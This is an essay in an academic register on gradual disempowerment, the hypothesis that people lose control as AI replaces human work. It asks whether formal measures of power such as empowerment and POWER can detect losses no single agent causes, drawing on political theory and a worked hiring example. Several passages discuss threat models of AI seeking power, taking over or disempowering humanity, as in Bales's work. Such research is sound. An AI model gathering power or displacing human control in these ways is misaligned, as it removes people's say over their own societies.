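# Formal measures of power and the loss of human options that no single agent causes

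## What it means to lose options when no one takes them

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose control of their societies without anyone taking it from them. Firms, governments and households would hand human work and judgement to artificial intelligence one decision at a time, each for ordinary reasons, until people had little say over how their societies are run. Most discussion of catastrophic risk from AI instead concerns an AI system, or a person using one, seizing power.

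AI safety researchers also have mathematical measures of power. The three that come up most are empowerment, which concerns how much an agent's actions shape its future; POWER, the average of the best an agent could achieve across many goals; and attainable-utility penalties, which score an action by how much it changes what an agent can achieve. All three grew out of work on single agents. It is unclear whether they can measure a loss that no single agent caused, and some people suspect that their definitions make this impossible.

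### The worry

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well at present, partly because they cannot run without people. People influence them openly through votes, boycotts and strikes. The need for workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences also gives people influence, which is easy to overlook because it has never been absent. In the United States, labour has taken around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent, so money mostly comes from people's work and is mostly spent on what people want. If AI does the work more cheaply, that link weakens. A firm that insists on close human oversight is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. A state that lives off taxes on AI profits has less reason to respond to its citizens, much as some oil-funded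 states do now. The losses also reinforce one another. Companies can spend new wealth on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, and citizens who depend on the state for their income have less leverage over it. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, which the paper counts as an existential catastrophe. This can happen without a plot or "any deliberate or even agentic action by AIs", because individuals and institutions are following their local incentives, and each AI system may be doing just what its owner asked.

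Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the scenario unfolds far too smoothly because every feedback loop in it makes matters worse. People are only onlookers in it, although past technologies met organised resistance. English textile workers revolted against power looms in 1811 and 1812, rioters broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and unions in the creative industries have already bargained and struck over AI. The scenario also assumes much the same rollout everywhere, while the United States, the European Union and China have very different rules and institutions. Jedlička therefore expects branching paths, some with backlash, reversal or open conflict, and grants that others may still end in the kind of disempowerment the thesis describes.

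This seems right as a criticism of the forecast. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss revolt, but mainly to argue that an AI-equipped security apparatus could prevent it, which is weak support for a conclusion about all of humanity. The criticism applies less to the concept. If half the world resists successfully, people in the other half can still suffer a loss that no one in particular inflicted. Resistance also depends on people noticing what threatens them, as the Luddites did. In the milder version of the scenario, humans stay rich in absolute terms, and healthy growth figures hide their shrinking share of economic influence.

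*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes posted online, raises a different doubt. If wages disappear, income still flows to whoever owns capital, and the owners are people. On this view, the mechanisms leave most people weak and a few very strong, unless the AI systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their owners don't share. This matters a good deal for whether humanity as a whole loses control, but less for someone who loses power. By the notes' own account, the few could gain their power simply by letting markets and culture take their course.

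Part of this dispute would be easier to settle if people could measure the loss. Kulveit and colleagues ask for ways to detect and quantify it, and suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. These indicators don't define what people are losing. In the military context, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. Existing measures of power are the natural place to look for one, but *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a taxonomy of such risks, characterises gradual loss of control by the absence of a single agent and a single defining event.

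### States, actions and a worker with eight options

The measures share a simple model of the world, usually a Markov decision process. At each time step, the world is in a *state*, which describes everything that matters for what can happen next. The agent picks an *action*, and the world moves to a new state. A *policy* specifies the agent's action, or the odds of each action, in every state. Some models also have a reward function, which represents a goal by assigning numbers to states or actions.

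The remaining component is the *environment dynamics*, the rule for how the world changes given the agent's action. Researchers write it as p(s′ | s, a), the probability that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, so earlier history matters only if the modeller has included it in the description of s.

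A lot can go into the environment dynamics. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that irreversible changes can happen through the forces of nature or through the actions of other agents, and a single-agent model treats both the same way. To see how other agents get absorbed, let b stand for everything the firms in an economy do at one step, let σ(b | s) be the probability that they do it, and let P be the full rule that takes both the worker's action and theirs. The rule that the worker faces is then

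$$p(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \sigma(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b).$$

The firms appear only on the right-hand side of the equation, so the worker may face the same p whether ten firms or a drought closes a line of work. Leaving the firms out of p is standard and often sensible. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), for instance, holds the robot's policy fixed while calculating what a human could achieve under each of a series of hypothetical goals. But anyone who wants to know afterwards which firm did what has to go back to the right-hand side.

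A hypothetical worker choosing an occupation is at first certain to get whichever of eight outcomes she picks. Later she can reach only two. She is still certain to get whichever of the two she picks, and anything else she tries also leads to one of them. The example has three versions, which differ in how the other six outcomes closed.

- In version A, one firm controls entry to the six occupations, and its AI system closes them.
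- In version B, ten firms recruit for the six occupations. The six close once at least six of the firms have automated their hiring, and all ten do. (Picture a training college that can stay open only while at least five firms recruit its graduates.)
- In version C, demand shifts away from what the six occupations produce. No system acts.

In all three versions, the worker starts with the same eight outcomes and is left with the same two. Holding her loss fixed is artificial, but it means that any difference in a measure's results must come from how the measure handles causes.

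*Agentless disempowerment* is a loss of people's options that nobody can trace to any one agent's action. Version C is a case of it and Version A is not. Version C qualifies only because the example treats the customers as part of the environment dynamics, although someone could model their purchases as actions, since they are people too. Version B is harder to classify because the ten firms closed the six occupations together, but if any one of them had kept hiring in the old way, the other nine would still have closed them.

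The example leaves out whether the worker could ever get her options back, because a loss has to be measured before asking whether it is permanent. The full thesis does need to address permanence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing decisions to AI does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, since people may keep effective decision rights and the means to replace the system.

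### Whose options, whose doing, compared with what

The claim "The system disempowered the worker" combines three choices, and anyone defining a formal measure has to make each one or deliberately leave it out.

A measure of power has to describe some agent's options or control. That agent is the *affected agent*, here the worker, but it need not be a person. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) penalise an AI system for changing its own ability to pursue a range of side goals, so the affected agent is the AI system. A worker's options count only to the extent that they are linked to the system's. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) instead gives each individual human a power score.

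The *charged agent* is the agent to whose action a measure attributes a change in someone's options. In version A, the worker is affected and the firm's system is charged. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines this split in simulated grid worlds, where an assistant that helps its user can reduce a bystander's influence over their shared surroundings without any malicious intent. Other measures have no charged agent. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure of that name and called it "agent-centric", referring to the agent whose control it measures. A reader who hears that a measure is about "an agent" can easily take this for a claim about responsibility, which seems to cause much of the confusion over losses that no single agent causes.

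The third choice is the *baseline*, the state or course of events to which one compares the actual one. It might be how things stood at the start, how they would have gone if the system had never acted, or how they would have gone if it had skipped only its latest action. Suppose that in version C an AI system is working somewhere in the town and affects none of this. The worker has lost six outcomes compared with her own earlier situation, but none compared with a world in which the system did nothing, because demand would have shifted anyway.

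Krakovna and colleagues separate the choice of baseline from the choice of how to measure distance from it, for a practical reason. If a designer penalises a robot for any departure from the starting state, the robot gains by preventing changes it didn't cause, including things that people around it are doing for themselves. A baseline of inaction removes that incentive. The penalty is therefore meant to overlook changes that the robot didn't cause. This is a good property in a rule for robots, but the same rule may not be a good way to find out what has happened to people.

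### Measuring a level and measuring a difference

A *level measure* gives the amount of power an agent has in a state, regardless of who caused it. A *comparison measure* scores an action or policy by the difference it makes relative to a baseline.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) treats power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Its measure, POWER, gives the level of power an agent has in a given state, based on that state, a distribution over possible reward functions and a discount rate (the weight that later rewards get relative to earlier ones). The formula does not take the agent's past into account. The paper also defines one action as seeking more power than another if the states it leads to have, on average, at least as much POWER. In this definition, the agent that acts is also the agent whose power is measured, which suits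 the paper's question of whether capable agents would tend to gather power for themselves.

The human power score in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* is also a level measure. Under one of its axioms, a person's power in a state depends only on how their abilities to attain goals are distributed across the possible goals. A person with the same abilities in two states therefore has the same power in both, whether one firm, ten firms or the weather produced the second.

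Empowerment also belongs in this group. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the measure, describes it as a measure of influence, but the definition counts only potential influence, meaning what the agent could do to its surroundings, whether or not it ever does. A worker who never changes jobs still has whatever empowerment her open options give her.

If we apply a level measure to the worker before and after and subtract, the drop is the same in versions A, B and C, because she can reach the same outcomes in each. The difference shows a loss but doesn't attribute it to anyone. Comparison measures do tie a change to an action, but this limits which changes they can register. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues designed the penalty to be zero for inaction, so a system that does nothing is not penalized, however badly things go for the worker in the meantime.

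### The charge against the measures

The suspicion that formal measures of power miss agentless disempowerment comes down to a short argument:

1. The measures describe change relative to a designated agent.
2. They count as disempowerment only what that agent's action brings about.
3. Agentless losses have no such agent.
4. So the measures define agentless losses away.

The conclusion follows only if "designated agent" means the charged agent throughout. Premise 1 gets much of its appeal from being read as a claim about the affected agent, whom all of these measures designate. The worker is present in all three versions, but a level measure doesn't describe a change until someone subtracts one level from another. So whether premise 1 holds in the sense the argument needs depends on the measure. The worry behind the premise still has some merit. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex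 Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the usual single-agent formulation of empowerment does not extend directly to several interacting agents. To use it, a modeller has to pick one agent and treat the rest as part of the environment dynamics, or write a new definition.

Whether premise 2 holds depends even more on the measure. It is false of a level measure, which attributes nothing to anyone's action. For a comparison measure, it depends on the baseline. If the baseline is inaction, the premise holds more or less by construction, because whatever would have happened anyway appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. If the baseline is the starting state, the premise fails, and a system can be penalized for changes it had no part in. That is a strange way to treat the system, but the measure at least includes those changes.

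Premise 3 depends less on the formulas than on how the modeller divides the world into agents and surroundings, and on what counts as an agent causing something. In version C, the premise holds if the modeller treats the customers as part of the surroundings. Whether a loss that no agent caused is a loss of *power* at all is a philosophical dispute that no choice of formula will settle. Version B has many agents, but none whose action alone made the difference, and someone willing to hold all ten firms jointly responsible would reject the premise there.

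"Define away" could mean two things. In version C, a level measure records a fall in the worker's score but does not attribute it to anyone. If we use a comparison with inaction instead, there may be no fall to attribute. The second failure is much more serious, and the argument as it stands does not distinguish the two.

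## Whether power needs a powerful agent

Long before AI researchers wrote formulas for power, political theorists were arguing about whether people can be subject to power that nobody holds. In the 1950s, American political scientists studied who governed particular cities and ended up disagreeing about what power is. Some thought that finding power meant finding someone who had it. Later critics thought that laws, markets and customs could keep people down even with no one in charge.

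The political scientist Clarissa Hayward and the sociologist Steven Lukes debate this question in *Nobody to Shoot?*, a written dialogue from 2008. The title comes from John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*, in which a tenant farmer wants to shoot the tractor driver who is about to bulldoze his house. The driver explains that someone else would soon take his place, that the bank has its orders too, and that maybe there is nobody to shoot. Hayward and Lukes agree that anyone who studies power should be concerned with people in the farmer's position, but they disagree about whether "power" is the right word when no identifiable person or organisation seems responsible.

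### Landlords, officials and suburbs

For Lukes, one of the main reasons to have a concept of power is to work out whom to hold responsible. He thinks both people and organisations can have power, and that they can have it without using it, exercise it by failing to act, or use it with effects they don't intend. His main example is the lack of decent housing for poor and Black residents of older American cities. A landlord who turns away Black tenants has power over them, and so does a corrupt official. So does an honest official whose routine decisions could have made a difference, even if she never noticed the problem. Part of the outcome may also come from large numbers of renters, buyers and lenders each pursuing their own interests. Lukes calls that part structural and doesn't count it as power.

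Lukes's conceptual reason for drawing the line there is that agents have power only if they could have acted otherwise. An official with only one course open to her merely passes on the constraints she is under. Politically, he worries that if a system can be blamed, people who could have acted will hide behind it. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Pentagon officials said the Constitution required state and local authorities to respond first, and others blamed a failure of "the system". But a sheriff in Michigan ignored his governor's plea to wait for formal requests before sending help. Lukes admits that where constraint ends and power begins is a matter of judgement that people will dispute.

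Hayward examines the part of the same housing example that Lukes calls structural. Over the twentieth century, industry and white middle-class families left the older cities, which eroded the tax base just as large numbers of African Americans were arriving from the rural South. Nobody coordinated this, and most people wouldn't blame a family for moving to the suburbs. But people had made choices that encouraged these moves. Public and private investors directed money to the suburbs, and suburban municipalities could raise taxes for their own residents' services and use zoning to keep out apartment blocks.

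The history of federal mortgage insurance shows how a constraint can outlast the agents who created it. From the 1930s to the early 1960s, the Federal Housing Administration insured the mortgages on close to a third of new housing in the United States, and less than 2 per cent of those mortgages went to African Americans. In that period, it is fairly easy to identify who was constraining whom. But the programme also gave white homeowners a financial interest in keeping their neighbourhoods white, and that interest outlasted the programme. Hayward argues that by 2008 no government agency was discriminating in mortgage lending, but homeowners protecting their investments were still reproducing much of the old pattern.

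She doesn't want to call every misfortune power. A constraint has to meet four conditions:

- It is social in origin, so a drought doesn't count, although a government's neglect of the people it affects might.
- It is significant, meaning that it seriously limits what people can do or be.
- It is inegalitarian, limiting some people much more than others.
- It is remediable, so that people could change it or its effects, for instance by limiting the autonomy of suburban municipalities.

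None of these conditions requires a culprit. Instead of assigning blame, Hayward relies on the philosopher Iris Young's idea of shared political responsibility, under which people who jointly contribute to an outcome have a duty to help change it even if none of them is at fault. Hayward's earlier article *On power and responsibility* (2006) proposes judging power relations by how far they let the people they affect take part in reshaping them. Version C of the hiring example, where demand shifts, clearly meets the conditions of social origin and significance. Whether it meets the other two depends on facts the example leaves out, such as who else lost their options and whether retraining would help.

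Lukes's and Hayward's positions are closer than they look. Lukes grants that officials who did nothing to cause segregation, but could help to end it, are to that extent responsible and therefore powerful. Hayward's fourth condition, that a constraint be remediable, implies that somebody could remedy it, at least together with others. It therefore almost guarantees that there are powerful agents in Lukes's sense, except where the only people who could change things are a crowd that has never organised. The main question seems to be whether such a crowd is an agent. Lukes's concession also shows that "responsible" can mean either having caused a loss or being able to repair it, and a formal measure that traces losses to past actions covers only the first meaning.

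### Power or systematic luck

Keith Dowding, a political scientist who works with rational choice theory, thinks that a lot of what people call power is luck. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005) sets out his view to attack it. Dowding's view builds on definitions by the political philosopher Brian Barry. Your *luck* is the probability of getting what you want without trying, and your *decisiveness* is how much that probability rises if you try. If a law you favour has a 90 per cent chance of passing whatever you do, your luck is 0.9 and your decisiveness is at most 0.1. The more opposition you could overcome, the more power you have. On this account, a country whose interests happen to match those of the United States will often get its way through luck rather than power.

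Dowding adds that luck can be systematic, because some positions in society reliably bring people what they want without effort. Capitalists are his main example. Governments that have to win the next election won't attempt a transition to socialism, so owners of capital seldom need to defend themselves against one. They may also be powerful, and Dowding thinks this can be tested empirically by observing whether they can respond when someone challenges their interests, as they could if they were powerful rather than just lucky.

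Bad luck can be systematic too. A group may fail to get what it needs because its members can't organise, even though no one has stopped them. Dowding's "blame fallacy" is the mistake of concluding that, because some people are powerless, powerful people are keeping them that way.

Lukes and Haglund reply that owners of capital constrain politicians just by doing business as usual, because a government's chances of re-election depend on how those owners invest. Their power also varies between countries. The Scandinavian countries distribute income and welfare quite differently from others, which suggests that past political choices matter more than fate. Such choices often created the obstacles to organising too. In the United States, companies that break the law to keep unions out face mild penalties, and President Reagan broke the air traffic controllers' strike in the early 1980s. Lukes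 and Haglund argue that Dowding misses such things because he assumes that people exercise power over others only when they deliberately change their incentives. This narrow definition makes it easy to show that power is absent, and the unequal results then no longer look like a political matter.

This is the closest precedent for the charge that formal measures define away losses that no single agent causes. The dispute is partly about the word "luck". Dowding says he means something more like fortune than chance, and one can accept his definitions and still ask why the same people are fortunate every time. Lukes and Haglund agree that anyone who suspects power has to provide evidence of it. Their point about history is harder to answer. If we apply a definition at a single moment, we take everyone's position at that moment as given, including any disadvantage that earlier uses of power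 created. Level measures have the same limitation.

However, Lukes and Haglund suspect that there are agents behind what Dowding calls luck, and they want a definition of power broad enough to include them. They aren't defending power without agents, so the precedent is weaker than it seems. If they are right, a narrow measure will miss agents who act indirectly or by inaction, but that is different from missing a loss that no agent caused.

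*Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (Abizadeh 2025) extends their side of the argument, arguing that people can have power over an outcome without acting and even without causing it. A mafia godfather whose men guess his wishes and carry them out is more powerful than a mafioso who has to plead and bribe, although Barry would have to count the unasked-for service as luck. For Abizadeh, power depends on whether the outcome would come about if the agent favoured it. Men can have this sort of power in a society where others defer to their preferences. This power still belongs to an agent, and Abizadeh distinguishes it from the power of social structures themselves, which he sets aside.

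### Domination with and without a dominator

Republican political philosophers, who trace their ideas to ancient Rome, hold that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because everything the slave does depends on the master's continued goodwill. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) defines a person as dominated in a choice if another agent has the power to interfere in it more or less at will, even if the agent never does. An employer who could fire you for your political opinions dominates you in this respect even if he lets you say what you like.

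This definition needs an agent, and Pettit is strict about what counts as one. The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that any number of other people could in principle band together against you, so on Pettit's view everybody would be dominated all the time. Pettit answers that an existing agent's ability to interfere with you is different from the possibility that such an agent could form. A group can dominate only if it is organised enough to pursue a goal or its members know they can count on one another. Strangers who happen to dislike the same person don't dominate him, but hostile customers in a café do if each knows that the others would back an attempt to drive him out.

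Bryan (2022) reports in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market* that Pettit's earlier reason for insisting on intention was that, without it, we couldn't distinguish between protecting people against one another and protecting them against chance and scarcity. This distinction is sensible for a theory of freedom, but it also means that if a person's options disappear because demand has shifted, Pettit can call it a misfortune or an injustice but not domination.

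*Does a Mugger Dominate?* (Gädeke 2020) argues that Pettit's account of domination leaves out too much of the social context in which agents act. Its example is a mugger with a gun in a park. If the mere capacity to interfere is enough for domination, he seems to dominate everyone in range, including a sunbather who hasn't noticed him. If he dominates only the person he is pointing the gun at, domination is no different from interference. Gädeke proposes that power amounts to domination only if social norms and practices support it. In a society that punishes muggers, the man with the gun is still dangerous, but his power is opportunistic and ends when the police arrive. Where people tolerate the mugging of women, his power over women is robust because neighbours, police officers and judges, whom Gädeke calls peripheral agents, let him get away with it. Pettit still counts the opportunistic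 mugger as dominating his victim.

Gädeke also describes *systemic domination*, which has no particular dominator. A woman in a sexist society might arrange her life so that no man is in a position to interfere with her, but she would still live under norms that she can't shape and that deny her equal standing. Countless peripheral agents keep these norms going through their daily behaviour, so systemic domination isn't agentless in every sense, as Gädeke notes in a footnote. But none of these agents individually dominates her. In Gädeke's view, the system has no power beyond that of the agents who act within it.

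Hasan (2021), in *Republicanism and Structural Domination*, goes further and argues that institutions themselves dominate. On this account, the institution of slavery dominates the slave, and labour law dominates the worker. Hasan contends that without this conception we misdescribe even the standard cases, in which other republicans identify only the master or the boss as dominating.

The labour-market version of this dispute is the closest to the case of the worker with eight options. Pettit and the political theorist Frank Lovett regard free exchange in a competitive market as a model of non-domination, since a worker who dislikes one employer can go to another. Alex Gourevitch, whose work Bryan develops, replies that workers without property have "many masters", because they can leave any particular employer but have no reasonable alternative to working for one of them. On this view,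 domination requires only that owners defend the distribution of property that leaves a worker dependent, even if they intend nothing towards her in particular.

Bryan thinks that even this puts too much weight on interference, and that what matters is that people need others' cooperation to make a living and get it on terms that ignore their interests. This can be true of someone who has no employer, such as a developer whose apps need a place in Apple's or Google's store. It can also be true of whole cities, 238 of which competed for Amazon's second headquarters in 2017 with offers that included tax incentives and renamed streets. Bryan adds that owners may not recognise that they have such power over people they have never heard of.

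Pettit, by contrast, holds that someone unaware of a power to interfere doesn't really have it. Bryan's account fits gradual disempowerment better, since gradual disempowerment works mainly through markets that stop depending on people. But Bryan's account still includes a class of owners on whom workers depend, and it isn't clear how much of it would still hold if the owners were as subject to competitive pressure as everyone else.

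### If only individuals act, does every loss have an author?

This question is part of what social theorists call the agent–structure problem, which concerns how much of what happens to people we should explain by choices, and how much by the rules, roles and distribution of property within which people choose. The two are hard to separate because people keep rules in force by following them, and the rules affect which choices benefit them. Bates (2010), in *Re-structuring Power*, argues that neither Lukes nor Hayward fully shows how power works through both, and that some real cases fit neither framework.

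Dowding argues in *Agency and structure* (2008) that the divide between agency and structure is false, though our language makes it impossible to avoid entirely. An account of agents and an account of structures can both be true of the same events. A writer chooses between them based on the question and on whom the writer wants to hold responsible. Dowding doesn't conclude from this that statements about who has power can't be objective. If he is right, some of the disagreement between Lukes and Hayward is about what to do next rather than what happened in American cities.

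*Methodological individualism*, a doctrine often associated with the sociologist Max Weber, holds that a social event has to be explained by what individual people did and why. An explanation of a recession, for instance, has to cover why people stopped buying, lending and hiring. Someone who accepts this might suspect that agentless disempowerment is a confused idea, because if only individuals act, some individual must have caused the loss.

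That doesn't follow. Compare these two claims:

1. Only individuals act.
2. Every loss has an individual author, meaning one person whose action brought it about.

When six people carry a piano upstairs, individuals do all the carrying, but none of them carries it alone. The first claim is true of this case, but the counterpart of the second is false. Losses can work in the same way. Households, firms and officials took every step in the decline of an American city's tax base, but the family that moved out in a given week didn't cause the decline. The first claim implies at most that if a loss is social in origin, *some* individuals' actions produced it. Concluding that a single individual produced it requires a further premise, and that premise is in dispute in a case like that of the ten firms, none of which made the difference alone.

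In Gädeke's account, all power belongs to agents, yet some people are dominated without any particular agent dominating them. Her position shows that the two views are consistent.

An individualist could make the weaker claim that several individuals cause each such loss and that each is answerable for a share. This may well be right, but the fact that only individuals act doesn't tell us how to divide the loss into shares. Another option is to treat the group as the agent that caused the loss. On Pettit's conditions, that works for a cartel but not for ten firms that make the same decision separately.

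This does not prove that losses that no single agent causes are common. In many cases that people call structural, someone wrote the zoning code or the lending rules, and Lukes is right that those people are worth looking for.

### Whether AI has to gain what people lose

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales asks whether people would lose power if AI systems gained a great deal of it. He argues that the answer is not trivially yes, because one agent can gain some kinds of power without another losing any. He distinguishes *power-over*, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't, from *power-to*, the capacity to do a wide range of things. If one agent has illegitimate power over another, the other is automatically worse off in this respect. But several people can gain power-to at once. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer, for example,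 may become rich while everyone else becomes healthier, which increases the power-to of both.

The usual argument that AI systems would seek power is that things like money help with almost any goal. This argument is about power-to, so showing that people would lose out takes further argument. AI systems might, for example, use what they acquire to control people, or take resources that people need. Bales finds the case for radical disempowerment strongest if the systems have goals so broad that no amount of resources would satisfy them, and regards the evidence for this as speculative.

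For agentless losses, we need to ask the converse question of whether people can lose power without AI gaining any. Bales's article wasn't written to answer this, but it distinguishes three forms of human disempowerment, and the answer differs between them.

*Domination*, in Bales's sense, means being subject to someone's illegitimate power-over, so it can't occur unless someone has that power. *Incapacitation* is the loss of people's capacity to build a flourishing life. Bales discusses AI systems that bring it about, but this capacity is a form of power-to, which people can lose without anyone else gaining it. For example, when demand for a worker's skills disappears, she loses options that no other agent gains.

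The third form, *disenfranchisement*, is less clear-cut. Bales first describes it as a situation in which AI systems, instead of humans, play the key role in determining how society develops, which requires AI to gain influence. But Bales then says that humanity is disenfranchised to the extent that humans lack influence over civilisation's shape, which could be true even if nothing else had gained that influence. In the introduction, Bales describes a similar possibility, that the spread of AI systems might make the world too complicated for people to understand or meaningfully steer, and counts it as disempowerment without any takeover.

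Bales then sets such cases aside to concentrate on takeover. In several footnotes, Bales also sets aside the combined effects of many systems, because those would need a paper of their own. One footnote gives the example of many AI systems that each take a small quantity of resources and together leave people without enough. Each system would gain a little, and none would need to seek power over anyone. So humans can be disempowered without AI seizing power, and when the disempowerment takes the form of incapacitation, AI need not gain any power at all. These definitions can't settle how likely this is.

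The article also describes a case in which people keep the Earth and live well on it while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy. Nobody's daily options shrink, but humanity has no say in most of what civilisation becomes. Adding up individual people's options before and after would show no loss. A measure would show one only if it described people's share of influence over civilisation as a whole.

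### What each side would want a measure to calculate

Hayward could begin with a level measure, because her conditions don't require a charged agent. But a drop in one worker's score wouldn't be enough for her. She would want scores for different groups, to see whether the constraint is inegalitarian, and would compare them with the groups' scores under other rules that people could adopt. The baseline would then be an alternative institution, such as a metropolitan area without exclusionary zoning, rather than some agent's inaction. Her interest in whether people can reshape the rules suggests that the options should include political ones, which a count of reachable occupations leaves out. Hasan's account suggests a similar comparison, with a law or an institution in place of the charged agent used in other measures.

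A measure of Gädeke's systemic domination could not depend on which particular people surround the affected agent. If a woman's options stay just as limited when we replace the men around her with other men who follow the same norms, the limits come from the norms. Neither her score alone nor a comparison that changed one man's behaviour at a time would show this.

For Pettit, a fall in someone's options is neither necessary nor sufficient for domination. What counts is how far her options depend on another agent's will. Write O(s, π) for the number of options the worker has in state s if some other agent follows policy π. A rough index of that agent's hold over her is

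$$H(s) = \max_{\pi} O(s, \pi) - \min_{\pi} O(s, \pi).$$

If one firm controls entry to six of her eight occupations, H is six even if the firm never closes any of them. The index leaves out Pettit's other conditions, such as the agent's awareness of its power and the absence of effective checks on it. We also have to calculate the index for an existing agent, because letting π range over the joint policies of people who have never organised gives Kolodny's result that everyone dominates everyone.

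Under Dowding's definition, an agent's power stays the same when other people's preferences change, so to measure it we would have to work out what the agent could achieve across many possible sets of preferences. The usual single-agent model instead holds other people's dispositions fixed, so an agent surrounded by friends will score well partly because of what Dowding would call luck. Bryan would have a similar complaint. A worker may be able to get any of eight jobs only as long as the owners of capital find it worthwhile to hire her, and a score based on their present behaviour won't show how much she depends on it.

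Lukes would want the measure to name an agent who can be held responsible, even for doing nothing. The baseline therefore can't be inaction, because the federal officials who held back after Katrina would then bear no responsibility. Lukes and Haglund propose comparing a failure to act with an intervention that was feasible and for which we could hold the agent responsible. To put that into a formula, someone would have to specify in advance what the agent could reasonably have done, and the disagreements over New Orleans suggest it would be hard to get people to accept the answer.

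## Empowerment: how much one agent's actions shape its future

Of the three measures, empowerment is the easiest to apply to the worker with eight options, because it depends only on what she can do and what would happen if she did it, not on what she wants. In *Empowerment*, the 2005 paper that introduced the measure, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for what money, a chimpanzee's social status and the sugar around a bacterium have in common, which is that having more of any of them gives an organism more possibilities. Counting the available actions doesn't measure these possibilities, since two actions may have the same result and one action may have different results on different occasions.

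### Actions as messages

The definition borrows from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Think of the agent's action as a message, and of the state of the world afterwards as what arrives at the other end. The more reliably someone could work out the action from the resulting state, the more difference the action made. *Mutual information* expresses this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. For an agent in state s who takes action a with probability p(a), it is

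$$I(A;S' \mid s) = \sum_{a,\,s'} p(a)\,p(s' \mid s,a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s' \mid s,a)}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\,p(s' \mid s,a')}.$$

The fraction compares how likely an outcome is after one action with how likely it is on average across the agent's actions. If every action leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, every fraction is 1, every logarithm is 0, and the agent's choice gives no information about the outcome.

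Mutual information still depends on how often the agent takes each action. Empowerment removes this dependence by using whichever distribution p(a) gives the highest value:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S' \mid s).$$

Engineers call this maximum the capacity of a channel. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) illustrates why the maximisation matters with an agent that has 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent picked uniformly, the mutual information would be less than a tenth of a bit, even though the agent can choose between two outcomes. Putting half the probability on the one action with a different effect gives the maximum of 1 bit. These probabilities are used only to score the state and need not describe how the agent behaves.

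The modeller must also choose how many steps to look ahead and which aspects of the future state to include. When looking more than one step ahead, A stands for a whole sequence of actions and S′ for the state at the end of it. Klyubin and colleagues include only the aspects that the agent's sensors pick up. By this measure, if you can make a certain neuron fire but never perceive any result, that control doesn't add to your empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon could observe the neuron firing.

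### Three bits, then one

The 2013 introduction *Empowerment* shows that when each action has one certain outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach. The worker therefore starts with log₂ 8 = 3 bits and has log₂ 2 = 1 bit once she can reach only two occupations. Suppose she can still send eight kinds of application, but seven now lead to a warehouse job and one to a care job. Choosing uniformly among the eight would give only 0.54 bits. Her empowerment is still 1 bit, because it is the maximum over all probability distributions on her actions, and she can choose one that makes the two jobs equally likely.

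She loses 2 bits of empowerment in each of versions A, B and C, because the formula includes p(s′ | s, a) but nothing about how that rule came about. Empowerment therefore measures the loss even when no agent caused it, but the two scores don't show which version happened.

Because empowerment is logarithmic, halving the number of options always reduces it by one bit. Going from 1,000 occupations to 500 reduces empowerment as much as going from two to one, which leaves the worker no choice. The theory doesn't show that people's actual losses follow a logarithmic curve, though it seems reasonable that each option should matter more when there are few.

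The modeller's choices can matter more than who caused the loss. If the model includes only whether the worker has a job, and she always gets one, her empowerment is zero both before and after, so the loss does not show up in the measure. The choice of horizon can also change when the loss appears. If demand will shift within five years whatever she does, her one-year empowerment may still be 3 bits when her five-year empowerment is already 1 bit. A longer horizon could therefore reveal a slow decline earlier, provided the modeller's forecast is good.

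### Where the other agents go

Klyubin and colleagues' model has variables for the agent's sensor, its actuator, and the rest of the system, R. Any other agents are part of R.

A more recent paper makes this step explicit. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig consider a human h and a robot r that act at the same time. To calculate the human's empowerment, they first average the robot's action b into the rule that the human faces, the same step that earlier made the firms part of the worker's surroundings:

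$$p(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi_r(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b).$$

Here a is the human's action, π_r is the robot's policy, and P is the full rule for how the world responds to both of them. The notation 𝔈_h(s | π_r) at least shows that the score is the human's empowerment under a particular robot policy.

In version A, the firm's system has changed its policy, π_r, and in version C demand has changed instead. The worker's new p is the same in both, so we can't tell from p whether the system's policy or the world has changed.

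Averaging also turns other agents' unpredictability into noise. Suppose there is an even chance that the six occupations will be closed by the time the worker applies, and that applications to closed occupations end up equally often in each of the two that remain. If she can find out before choosing, she has 3 bits half the time and 1 bit the other half, so 2 bits on average. If she can't, she has about 1.81 bits. The 2013 introduction *Empowerment* states the general result that an agent's empowerment is never higher when it has to average over circumstances it can't distinguish than when it knows which one it is in.

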